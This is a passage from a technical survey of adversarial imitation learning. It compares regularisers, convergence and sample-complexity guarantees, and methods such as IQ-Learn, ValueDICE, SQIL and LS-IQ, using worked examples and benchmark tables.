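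Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the discriminator can stretch its input, was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay performed almost as well, though adversarial imitation papers had rarely used the last two, which are standard in supervised learning. On the four easiest robots, all standard benchmarks, agents could achieve excellent results without an explicit regulariser.

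That last finding contradicts the claim that a Lipschitz penalty is necessary. In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues answer that dropout and weight decay also make the discriminator smoother, though less directly. This is a reasonable explanation for those two methods, but it doesn't cover the runs with no regulariser. A low discriminator learning rate may explain those. Without a regulariser that acts inside the network, the best rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow training is itself a form of regularisation. It also gives the policy time to keep up with the reward.

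In the study, rescaling the observations to a standard range often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. A discriminator with one hidden layer worked best everywhere. Because the study ranked settings by the true reward, which an imitation learner doesn't have, good settings will be harder to identify on a new task.

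Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) ran a much smaller comparison in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, using four robots in a different, less familiar simulator. They gave each method the same tuning budget and used a gradient penalty for every adversarial method.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1078 | 1107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1006 | 220 |
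| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1411 | 497 | 519 |

Cloning beat all three adversarial methods on every task except Walker, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. A weak reinforcement-learning algorithm may explain the results on Walker, where training on the true reward reached only 536. But the same algorithm scored 1299 with the true reward on HalfCheetah, so its weakness can't explain the results there. Each method had only five runs, and scores varied widely between runs.

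### Human demonstrations

In nearly all these experiments, the agent imitates a trained policy instead of a person. Orsini and colleagues found that the source of the demonstrations affects which design choices work best. AIRL's reward worked best with artificial demonstrations and absorbing states, while GAIL's worked best with human demonstrations. More regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower discriminator learning rates also worked better with human data. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions improved performance on most tasks with artificial data but reduced it with human data.

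They suggest several reasons. People pause to think, so the most common recorded action in a state may be to do nothing. The demonstrators could also stop when they considered the task finished, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps, so an exact match may be impossible. Reverse KL, the divergence behind AIRL's reward, becomes infinite if the learner visits any state the expert never visits, whereas GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite.

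The human data covered only the door and hammer environments, and some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures. Orsini and colleagues draw no general ranking from these two environments, but they warn that researchers who test only on artificial demonstrations may choose algorithms that perform poorly on human demonstrations.

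## What convergence and sample guarantees have been proved

Adversarial imitation can fail in three ways even when implemented correctly. Training may never converge, it may converge to a policy unlike the expert's, or it may closely fit demonstrations that are too few to represent the expert. Most of the theorems below rule out only one or two of these failures.

### Reaching a stationary point

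Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a version of GAIL reaches a *stationary point*, where further small gradient steps change neither the policy nor the reward. The reward is linear in fixed features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot g(s,a)$, and the objective subtracts a penalty of $\frac\mu2\|\theta\|^2$. Each iteration takes one gradient step on the reward and one on the policy.

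The proof depends on the penalty, which gives each policy exactly one best $\theta$ and makes that $\theta$ change smoothly with the policy. Without the penalty, the best reward can jump when the policy changes slightly. A reward that updates fast enough can then stay close to the best one for the current policy, so the policy's step must be small relative to the reward's. In Zeng and colleagues' maximum-likelihood algorithm, the reward is instead the slower variable. Chen and colleagues then combine the objective with the sizes of the latest steps into a quantity that falls at every iteration, apart from sampling noise. General min-max problems have no such measure of progress. The algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ iterations, with about $1/\epsilon$ samples in each, to bring the squared gradient below $\epsilon$.

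A linear reward can be practical. In experiments on three control tasks, Chen and colleagues froze the first two layers of a reward network at random values and trained only the last. Training the whole network gave slightly better policies but was less stable and took longer to converge.

A stationary point can be a very poor policy. In the earlier task with two A/B choices, where the reward is $w$ for picking A both times and zero otherwise, the learner's gradient vanishes when its probability $p$ of picking A is zero. With a penalty of $w^2/2$, the $w$ that maximises the penalised gap is $0.64-p^2$, so never picking A is a stationary point even though the resulting gap, $(0.64-p^2)^2/2$, is largest there. To guarantee that training reaches the expert, a proof must exclude such points or, like the one for C-GAIL, assume that training starts close to the solution.

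### Why averages converge when the players cycle

Many of the global guarantees rely on *regret*. Treat training as a game of $K$ rounds, with policy $\pi_k$ and reward $r_k$ in round $k$, and write $M(\pi,r)=J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)$ for the imitation gap. Each side's regret compares its choices with the best single choice in hindsight:

$$R_r=\max_r\sum_k M(\pi_k,r)-\sum_k M(\pi_k,r_k),\qquad R_\pi=\sum_k M(\pi_k,r_k)-\min_\pi\sum_k M(\pi,r_k).$$

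An update rule is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than $K$ whatever the other side does. Suitably small gradient steps on a bounded linear objective have regret of order $\sqrt K$.

Adding the two regrets cancels the sum they share. Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that picks one of the $K$ policies at random before each episode, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward function. The mixture's return is the average of the policies' returns, and $M$ is linear in the reward, so dividing by $K$ gives

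$$\max_r M(\bar\pi,r)-\min_\pi M(\pi,\bar r)=\frac{R_r+R_\pi}{K}.$$

The left side is zero only at a saddle point. The expert has a gap of zero under every reward, so the minimum is at most zero, and

$$\max_r M(\bar\pi,r)\le\frac{R_r+R_\pi}{K}.$$

If both regrets are of order $\sqrt K$, the mixture's gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt K$ under every reward in the class.

The one-decision example shows how this can happen while training cycles. Summing its reward update, $w\leftarrow w+0.1(0.8-p)$, over $K$ rounds shows that the average of $0.8-p$ is exactly $10(w_K-w_0)/K$. With alternating updates from $p=0.7$ and $w=0$, $w$ stays between about $-0.1$ and $0.1$. After 1,000 rounds the average $p$ is therefore within about 0.001 of 0.8, although $p$ itself still swings between 0.7 and 0.9. The guarantee applies to the mixture, but implementations usually keep only the latest network.

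The policy side needs one more step, because returns are not convex in the policy. For any policy $\pi$ and reward $r$,

$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)=\sum_s\rho_{\pi_E}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)Q^\pi_r(s,a).$$

The weights $\rho_{\pi_E}(s)$ don't change during training, so each state is a separate linear problem. The learner can keep its regret small by multiplying each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

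### Very wide networks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, extend this argument to networks with one hidden layer. After $T$ iterations, the mixture's largest gap over the reward class is of order $1/\sqrt T$, plus a bias from the reward penalty.

This is possible because the proof assumes an extremely wide network. Training such a network can change its output a great deal while barely moving any single weight, so the network behaves almost as a linear function of its weights. The reward objective is then nearly concave, and the regret argument applies. But the proof requires a width of order $T^6$ for $T$ iterations. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes about $10^4$ iterations, and hence a width of order $10^{24}$, ignoring constants.

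Zhang and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities have a particular linear form, and that every policy during training covers the expert's behaviour. Coverage means that the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's stays bounded on average. Most robots violate this assumption early in training because they fall over within the first second.

### A reward objective with a single peak

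Instead of width, *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) assumes that the objective is *strongly concave* in the reward weights, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction. The paper allows nonlinear rewards and general transition probabilities. Its algorithm nearly solves the reward problem before each policy step, using on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ gradient steps, whereas GAIL takes one.

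This leaves a function $g(\pi)$, the largest penalised gap for each policy. For the projected-gradient version, they prove that $g(\pi)$ exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times the best first-order improvement available. A policy that no small change can improve must then be optimal. The constant is finite only if training reaches the states that matter. In the two-choice task, a learner that never picks A at either step has a zero gradient, even if it can set the two probabilities separately. Picking A first would earn no reward because the second choice is never A, and the learner never reaches the state where picking A second would earn reward.

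The TRPO version avoids that difficulty by updating the policy in every state, but it needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. This version needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples, or $1/\epsilon^2$ with an entropy term, compared with $1/\epsilon^4$ for projected gradients.

Guan and colleagues say that a penalty on the reward easily provides strong concavity, which is true for linear rewards. With a deep reward network, the penalty must outweigh the network's own curvature, so it may have to be very strong. The learner's unpenalised gap can be as large as the biggest penalty in the reward class plus $\epsilon$, so a strong penalty weakens the guarantee. A weak penalty introduces less bias but requires smaller policy steps.

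### How many demonstrations and episodes

Even a perfect optimiser has to estimate the expert's averages from $N$ demonstrations. In the one-decision example, the observed frequency of A has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16/N}$, so reducing that deviation to 0.01 takes 1,600 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that has the same square-root form and holds for all rewards in the class at once. The bound grows with the size of the class, so a small class needs less data, but two quite different policies may then have almost the same averages.

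The learner must also discover how the environment works, and it cannot find out where an action leads without trying it. *Optimistic exploration* adds a bonus to the estimated value of any action with little data, which leads the learner to try it. If the action is worse than estimated, the new data lowers the estimate. When the states fit in a table, online apprenticeship learning, an algorithm by Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, combines these bonuses with no-regret updates for the policy and the reward.

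*Provably and practically efficient adversarial imitation learning with general function approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends such guarantees to general function classes, including neural networks in principle. Its method, *OPT-AIL*, updates the reward with a no-regret rule. It fits $Q$ by minimising the Bellman error, the mismatch between $Q$ and the reward plus the next value, while favouring functions that predict high returns. The numbers of demonstrations and episodes needed both grow as $1/\epsilon^2$.

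The other factors in the bound are large. For a task of $H$ steps, with $\epsilon$ expressed as a fraction of the maximum return, the number of episodes is of order $H^2d/\epsilon^2$, multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the function classes. Here $d$ measures how many state-action pairs in a sequence a learner can still mispredict after seeing all the earlier ones. With $H=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is $10^8$ episodes before multiplying by $d$ and the logarithm, and $d$ may be enormous for a deep network.

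Pretraining can reduce the amount of interaction needed. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) derives a bound with a term for the initial reward's error in estimating the initial policy's gap. Pretraining the policy alone leaves that term large, which is consistent with Orsini and colleagues' finding that cloned policies soon got worse under an untrained discriminator. When both the policy and the reward are pretrained on the demonstrations, the terms that depend on $K$ also shrink as $N$ grows. A term of order $1/\sqrt N$ remains however long training runs.

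### Bounds that depend on the variance

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove guarantees that depend on how random the task is rather than on the worst case. Their algorithm, *MB-AIL*, keeps every environment model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy and model with the highest predicted return under the current reward.

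Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma_E^2$ be the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class. The number of demonstrations is of order

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\epsilon^2}+\frac1\epsilon,$$

multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the reward class. At $\epsilon=0.01$ and the maximum variance of 0.25, the formula gives 2,600. At a variance of 0.0025 it gives 125. The number of episodes also falls with the variance, but a term of order $1/\epsilon^2$ from the no-regret reward updates remains.

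Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which apply to any algorithm on a family of hard tasks. The number of demonstrations must be at least of order $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$, so their algorithm is close to the best possible in that respect. The number of episodes must be at least of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2(\log|\mathcal P|)^2e^{-N}}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate models and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the return over policies and rewards. They conclude that MB-AIL's use of interaction is nearly optimal when demonstrations are scarce. However, the factor $e^{-N}$ is already about $2\times10^{-9}$ with 20 demonstrations. The first bound requires on the order of 10,000 demonstrations for an error of 0.005 at a variance of 0.25, and with that many the second bound requires essentially no interaction. The two results therefore don't establish that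 an accurate learner needs $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

### Faster rates from curvature

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reach an error of order $1/K+1/N$ by penalising both the learner and the reward. One penalty is the KL divergence between the learner's policy and a fixed reference policy, which amounts to an entropy bonus if the reference is uniform. The other is a quadratic penalty on the reward, averaged over a mixture of the expert's and the learner's state-action pairs. The result holds for both stochastic and deterministic experts.

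The one-decision example shows why curvature helps. Suppose the learner already matches the expert, but sampling error makes the gap appear to be $0.01w$. Without a penalty, maximising over $|w|\le1$ gives $w=1$, and the estimated worst gap is off by 0.01. With a penalty of $w^2/2$, the maximum is at $w=0.01$. The correct choice is $w=0$, so the mistake lowers the true objective by $0.01^2/2=0.00005$. Near a curved maximum like this one, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so a sampling error of $1/\sqrt N$ lowers the true objective by only about $1/N$.

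The KL penalty has the same effect on exploration. If the bonus in episode $k$ is $1/\sqrt k$, the bonuses over 10,000 episodes add up to about 199 and their squares to about 9.8. The averages per episode are about 0.020 and 0.001.

These rates apply to the *regularised* gap, which includes the penalties. With the quadratic penalty above, the largest penalised gap for a learner that picks A with probability $p$ is $(0.8-p)^2/2$. When this gap is 0.01, $p$ is still wrong by 0.14. Getting $p$ within 0.01 requires a gap of 0.00005, which takes on the order of 20,000 demonstrations at a rate of $1/N$, so the advantage over $1/\epsilon^2$ is lost. The KL penalty also moves the solution away from the expert, as GAIL's entropy term does. Weaker penalties reduce these effects, but the bound grows in inverse proportion to their strength. Zhou and colleagues state that their rates don't carry over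 to the ordinary imitation gap.

### Cloning without a simulator

Foster and colleagues show that behavioural cloning has a better guarantee than the quadratic bound suggests. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class $\Pi$ contains it, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task appears only through $R$ and the size of the policy class.

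The proof considers whole trajectories instead of average errors per step. If the expert and the learner choose actions side by side, it makes no difference which of them is in control until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether the states come from the expert or the learner. A disagreement lowers the total reward by at most $R$. Minimising the usual cloning loss keeps the chance of disagreement small because it maximises the probability of entire recordings. A policy that gives every expert action a probability of 0.99 reproduces a 100-step recording only 37% of the time, and the logarithmic loss adds up the shortfalls from all 100 steps.

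This removes the extra factor of $H$ only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. If the expert randomises, the error can fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt N$. Foster and colleagues prove matching lower bounds that hold even for learners that can query the expert during training. In their experiments on Walker and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not noticeably increase cloning's error as a share of the return. The error grew in a bracket-matching language task, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex expert.

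The table compares the rates and gives their order of magnitude for $\epsilon=0.01$. It leaves out constants, task length and the sizes of the function classes.

| Result | Main assumption | What $\epsilon$ measures | Demonstrations | Simulator use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reward linear in fixed features, with a penalty | Squared gradient | Not counted | $1/\epsilon^2$ samples: 10,000 |
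| Zhang and colleagues | Enormous width, coverage | Imitation gap, apart from bias | Not counted | $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations: 10,000 |
| Guan and colleagues, projected gradient | Strong concavity in the reward weights | Regularised gap | Not counted | $1/\epsilon^4$ samples: 100 million |
| Xu and colleagues | Limited exploration difficulty | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon^2$: 10,000 | $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes: 10,000 |
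| Li and colleagues | Model class contains the true environment | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon^2$: 10,000, fewer at low variance | $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes: 10,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed penalties on policy and reward | Regularised gap | $1/\epsilon$: 100 | $1/\epsilon$ episodes: 100 |
| Foster and colleagues, deterministic expert | Policy class contains the expert | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon$: 100 | None |
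| Foster and colleagues, randomising expert | Policy class contains the expert | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon^2$: 10,000 | None |

For a tabular problem with 100 states and four actions, total reward at most 1 and 95% confidence, the deterministic cloning bound with the omitted factors included falls to 0.01 only at about 114,000 demonstrations.

### What still favours interaction

Cloning's guarantee weakens when the policy class doesn't contain the expert, as when a human demonstrator sees things the robot's camera misses. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon_0$ of steps, the standard bound includes a loss of order $RH\epsilon_0$ that more data can't remove. Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction helps in this case.

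A simulator can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed when the policy may differ at every step. Li and colleagues cite an adversarial method for tasks with $H$ steps, a table of states and a deterministic expert. It needs on the order of $H^{3/2}/\epsilon$ demonstrations per state, while offline cloning needs $H^2/\epsilon$. For a 100-step task, that is a tenfold reduction, ignoring constant factors.

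Prior knowledge of the reward can have a larger effect. The amount of data cloning needs depends on the number of candidate policies, while MB-AIL's requirement depends on the number of candidate rewards. If only one reward is possible, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. Cloning needs fewer demonstrations when a simple, deterministic expert acts in a noisy environment. Suppose the expert always presses a button that lights a lamp half the time, while a second button lights it 60% of the time. Cloning learns the expert's button from one demonstration. A learner that matches only how often the lamp lights would press the second button if the lamp happened to light in six of ten demonstrations.

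Foster and colleagues construct tasks in which interaction with the expert helps far more. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action corrects any mistake. Offline learners must learn the complicated rule, while DAgger needs to learn only the correction. DAgger has this advantage because it queries the expert about what to do in new states, which GAIL and its relatives cannot do.

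Experiments show the benefit of interacting with the environment more clearly than the theorems do. Li and colleagues trained each method on 64 demonstrations of Humanoid, with three random seeds. Cloning scored 343, GAIL 1,614, OPT-AIL 2,014 and MB-AIL 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885. On Hopper and Walker, OPT-AIL and MB-AIL scored nearly the same, and cloning reached 79% and 58% of the expert's score. The practical version of MB-AIL uses neural networks and approximate planning, so its success on Humanoid is evidence that learning a model of the environment helps, but doesn't test the bound.

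## Methods that remove or soften the game

C-GAIL damps the game between the reward and the policy, and the single-loop maximum-likelihood algorithm updates one of them more slowly, but both methods still train two networks that depend on each other. Other methods merge the two networks into one, fix the reward in advance, or limit how far the reward can move. These methods usually make training steadier, but most of them recover a poorer reward, bias the gradients, or become adversarial again when neural networks replace tables.

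### IQ-Learn: one function for the reward and the policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the regularised problem behind GAIL,

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)-H(\pi)-\psi(r),$$

and replace the reward with a soft action-value function $Q$. The derivation has three steps.

1. The soft value recursion says that $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$, with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Rearranging it gives the reward that any $Q$ implies:
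$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$
Each reward has exactly one soft-optimal $Q$, so searching over $Q$ covers every reward once.
2. The best policy for $r_Q$ is already known. It is $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, so the inner problem needs no training.
3. That policy's return plus entropy is $\mathbb E[V(s_0)]$, the soft value of the starting state. Substituting this leaves one maximisation over one function:
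$$\max_Q\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)\big]-\psi(r_Q).$$

In the two-action example, the episode ends after one choice, so $r_Q=Q$. Without a penalty, the objective is

$$0.8\,Q(A)+0.2\,Q(B)-\log\big(e^{Q(A)}+e^{Q(B)}\big).$$

Its derivative with respect to $Q(A)$ is 0.8 minus the learner's probability of picking A. The derivative is zero when $Q(A)-Q(B)=\ln4$, the same log-odds that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and AIRL reach.

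Behavioural cloning reaches them too, because IQ-Learn's objective without a penalty is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. The soft values cancel along the expert's trajectories, as they do in the maximum-likelihood fit. If $Q$ can take any value in each state, IQ-Learn without a penalty is therefore cloning, and the environment's dynamics don't affect it.

The penalty makes the objective depend on the dynamics again, because $r_Q$ depends on the next state. Garg and colleagues mostly use $\psi(r)=\frac1{4\alpha}\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2]$. The learner then minimises a $\chi^2$ divergence minus the entropy term, where the divergence sums $(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)^2/\rho_{\pi_E}$ over all state-action pairs. As in GAIL, the entropy term shifts the solution. With $\alpha=1$, the two-action learner picks A about 72% of the time when the entropy weight is 1, and 79.9% of the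 time when it is 0.01, a typical value in the paper's experiments.

Garg and colleagues tested how much knowing the dynamics helps on a 100-step task where the agent sometimes lands at random in a state missing from the only demonstration. One action there leads back to the demonstrated states. Behavioural cloning scored 54, while IQ-Learn, with access to the simulator, scored 100.

### Where the saddle point comes back

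Garg and colleagues prove that the single objective is concave in $Q$ for penalties under which a higher reward on expert data always helps. The quadratic penalty meets this condition only while rewards stay below $2\alpha$. Concavity in $Q$ also does not imply concavity in the weights of a network that computes $Q$.

With continuous actions, the sum inside $V$ becomes an integral that is intractable for a neural network, so the method trains a separate policy to approximate $\pi_Q$. It alternates between changing $Q$ to raise the objective and improving the policy with soft actor-critic, which lowers the same objective, so this is a min-max problem again. Garg and colleagues argue that it is a safer one because the policy always moves towards $\pi_Q$, whereas a policy that follows the objective's local gradient can move away from it. Their convergence argument assumes enough update steps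 and doesn't cover neural network errors.

With one demonstration of Humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On Atari with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on Pong and Space Invaders but reached only 70% of the expert's score on BeamRider.

### Does a reward computed from Q transfer?

Zeng and colleagues object that IQ-Learn gives up reward accuracy to make the policy easier to learn, because the learned $Q$ depends on the environment's dynamics and doesn't exactly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The dependence on dynamics is the more serious problem. The formula for $r_Q$ is a rearranged Bellman equation, so the equation fails only through approximation, for instance when the separate policy differs from $\pi_Q$. But adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves the policy unchanged and adds a shaping term to the reward,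 which is the ambiguity described in the section on AIRL.

In Zeng and colleagues' transfer test with the disabled ant, IQ-Learn's reward led to a score of $-1.0$, compared with 187.7 for the maximum-likelihood reward. In a second test, where each algorithm trained directly on the disabled ant with demonstrations from the healthy one, IQ-Learn scored $-11.8$, AIRL $-5.4$ and the state-only maximum-likelihood method 221.5.

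Garg and colleagues had already listed the dependence on dynamics as a limitation in their own paper. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to the trained $Q$. They also offer a version for learning state-only rewards, which replaces the expert's actions with the learner's in the first term of the objective. An idealised form of this version never increases the divergence between the expert's and the learner's state visits minus entropy. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they tried this version, so their scores are evidence against the standard method only.

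Garg and colleagues also report that the total reward IQ-Learn assigns to an episode correlates at 0.99 with the true total on Hopper. This is weak evidence that the learned reward would transfer to other environments, because shaping changes an episode's discounted total only by a term for the starting state. Even a badly shaped reward can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the true one in the environment where it was learned.

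### ValueDICE: a divergence without samples from the learner

IQ-Learn's change of variables has a predecessor in *ValueDICE*, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, designed to save simulator time. GAIL's discriminator needs fresh samples from every new policy, and reusing old ones, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* does, changes the divergence. ValueDICE keeps the correct divergence, reverse KL, and rewrites it so that the learner's samples drop out. It begins with an exact formula for normalised occupancy measures:

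$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\pi_E})=\min_x\;\log\mathbb E_{\rho_{\pi_E}}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

The second average is the one that needs the learner's samples. Now write $x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')]$, where the learner's policy chooses $a'$. The terms cancel from one step to the next, as they do in reward shaping, and only the start remains:

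$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\log\mathbb E_{\rho_{\pi_E}}\big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')]}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

Both averages now use only demonstrations, starting states and actions that the policy can generate without a simulator. The function $\nu$ also serves as the critic, so no separate reinforcement-learning algorithm is needed. But training is still a game between $\nu$ and $\pi$.

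The logarithm also makes batch estimates of the first term biased. For the coin-flipping learner in the two-action example, the best $x$ is $\log(0.5/0.8)\approx-0.47$ for A and $\log(0.5/0.2)\approx0.92$ for B. The average of $e^x$ over the expert's choices is 1, so the first term is zero. With a batch of one demonstration, the estimate is the log of a single exponential, which is just $x$, and it averages $-0.19$ instead of zero. Larger batches reduce this bias but don't remove it. Random transitions also add bias, because the average over next states is inside the exponential.

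Kostrikov and colleagues found that correcting the bias from small batches made little difference on their benchmarks. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) lists this bias as one of three faults in ValueDICE. The other two are that ValueDICE mixes in stored samples when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the matching problem, and that its change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) explains that the samples must come from a stationary distribution. It also reports that, on HalfCheetah, ValueDICE was sensitive to which reinforcement-learning algorithm produced the demonstrations and could fail to learn the expert's policy.

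### Fixed rewards: SQIL and LS-IQ

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses a fixed reward instead of learning one. It puts the demonstrations in the learner's replay buffer with a reward of 1 and gives everything the learner does itself a reward of 0. It then runs soft Q-learning on batches that are half demonstrations and half new experience. An agent that strays from the demonstrated states gets a higher return by going back to them.

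SQIL's loss is the average of $(r_Q-1)^2$ over demonstrations plus the average of $r_Q^2$ over the learner's experience. Expanding the first square gives $r_Q^2-2r_Q+1$. The squared terms penalise large implied rewards. The $-2r_Q$ term is a cloning loss plus a term that depends on the value of the starting state, by the cancellation described for IQ-Learn. Reddy and colleagues conclude that, apart from the starting-state term, SQIL approximates behavioural cloning with a penalty on implied rewards.

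SQIL's rewards are fixed, but the learner's incentive still changes. If the stored experience comes from the current policy, the average reward attached to a state-action pair is $\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)$, which is the output of GAIL's best discriminator. As the learner improves, this average falls towards one half everywhere, and the incentive to imitate fades. In the two-action example with an entropy weight of 1, SQIL settles on a policy that picks A only 57% of the time. Reddy and colleagues note the decay and recommend stopping once the loss has levelled off. They report that SQIL beat cloning and was competitive with GAIL on image-based games and simulated control tasks.

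Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, show that a version of IQ-Learn is also a fixed-reward method. A penalty on the expert's data alone lets the reward fall without limit wherever the learner goes and the expert doesn't. IQ-Learn's robot implementation therefore penalised the learner's pairs as well, without a theory for doing so. With normalised occupancy measures and a penalty of strength $c$ on an equal mixture of the two, the best reward is

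$$r^*=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi}{\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Completing the square turns the whole objective, apart from entropy and a constant, into

$$-\frac c2\,\Big(\mathbb E_{\rho_{\pi_E}}\big[(r_Q-\tfrac1c)^2\big]+\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\big[(r_Q+\tfrac1c)^2\big]\Big).$$

This is SQIL's loss with targets of $1/c$ and $-1/c$ in place of 1 and 0. The learner now minimises a bounded $\chi^2$ divergence between the expert and the mixture.

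Because the mixture penalty depends on the policy, the policy should maximise $r+\frac c2r^2$ plus entropy, and $\pi_Q$ no longer solves the inner problem exactly. Al-Hafez and colleagues add another critic to correct this, but it has little effect in their experiments. They get their largest improvement by assuming that the expert earns the top reward forever and training $Q$ on demonstrations towards the fixed value $\frac{1}{c(1-\gamma)}$ instead of an estimate that keeps changing. They acknowledge that this heuristic biases the method towards the expert's data and that they justify it only intuitively.

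Known rewards also give the absorbing state an exact value, which removes one source of termination bias. IQ-Learn sets that value to zero, and it often failed to reach the goal in a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode. The corrected version succeeded. LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn with 1 to 25 demonstrations. It did almost as well without the expert's actions, by training a second model to infer each action from the states before and after it.

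### Direct gradients and exact bounds

*f-IRL* learns an explicit reward without training it as the policy's adversary. It differentiates the divergence between the expert's and the learner's state distributions with respect to the reward weights. In a deterministic environment, the soft-optimal policy takes each trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$. The derivative of a state's expected visit count is therefore the covariance, across trajectories, between the visit count and the gradient of the trajectory's reward. Computing the divergence still requires an estimate of how the expert's state frequencies compare with the learner's. According to Zeng and colleagues, the single-loop version of f-IRL has no convergence guarantee.

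Chen and colleagues, whose trust-region method PIRO is described above, argue that SQIL, IQ-Learn and f-IRL all maximise the likelihood of the expert's behaviour. For f-IRL with forward KL, they state that the gradient of the KL objective is proportional to that of the likelihood. This is true when the agent makes a single choice of state, but not in general. Suppose the possible state sequences are $aa$, $ab$ and $bc$, and the expert always follows $aa$. With all rewards at zero, the likelihood gradient lowers the reward of $b$ twice as fast as that of $c$, while the forward-KL gradient lowers both equally. Both gradients are zero when the agent's state visits match the expert's.

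Arenz and Neumann's non-adversarial formulation (2020), as Al-Hafez and colleagues describe it, relies on trust-region updates to the policy. An identity for reverse KL shows why such a limit can replace the game. If $\rho_{\text{old}}$ is the occupancy measure of the previous policy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\pi_E})=-\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_{\text{old}}}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\text{old}}).$$

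The first term is minus the average of AIRL's ideal reward, frozen at the old policy. Any new policy that raises this average by more than the KL penalty lowers the divergence, so training has a measure of progress, which min-max problems lack. In the two-action example, the frozen rewards for a coin-flipping learner are 0.47 for A and $-0.92$ for B. Maximising these rewards alone would produce a policy that always chooses A. With the penalty, the best policy is proportional to $0.5\,e^{r}$, which chooses A exactly 80% of the time and B 20%.

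The identity holds only for the true ratio of occupancy measures, which the algorithm must estimate from samples. Arenz and Neumann's practical algorithm combines ValueDICE with a soft actor-critic update. Garg and colleagues note that it closely resembles the version of their own method that handles continuous actions and uses reverse KL as the divergence.

### Limiting how far the reward moves

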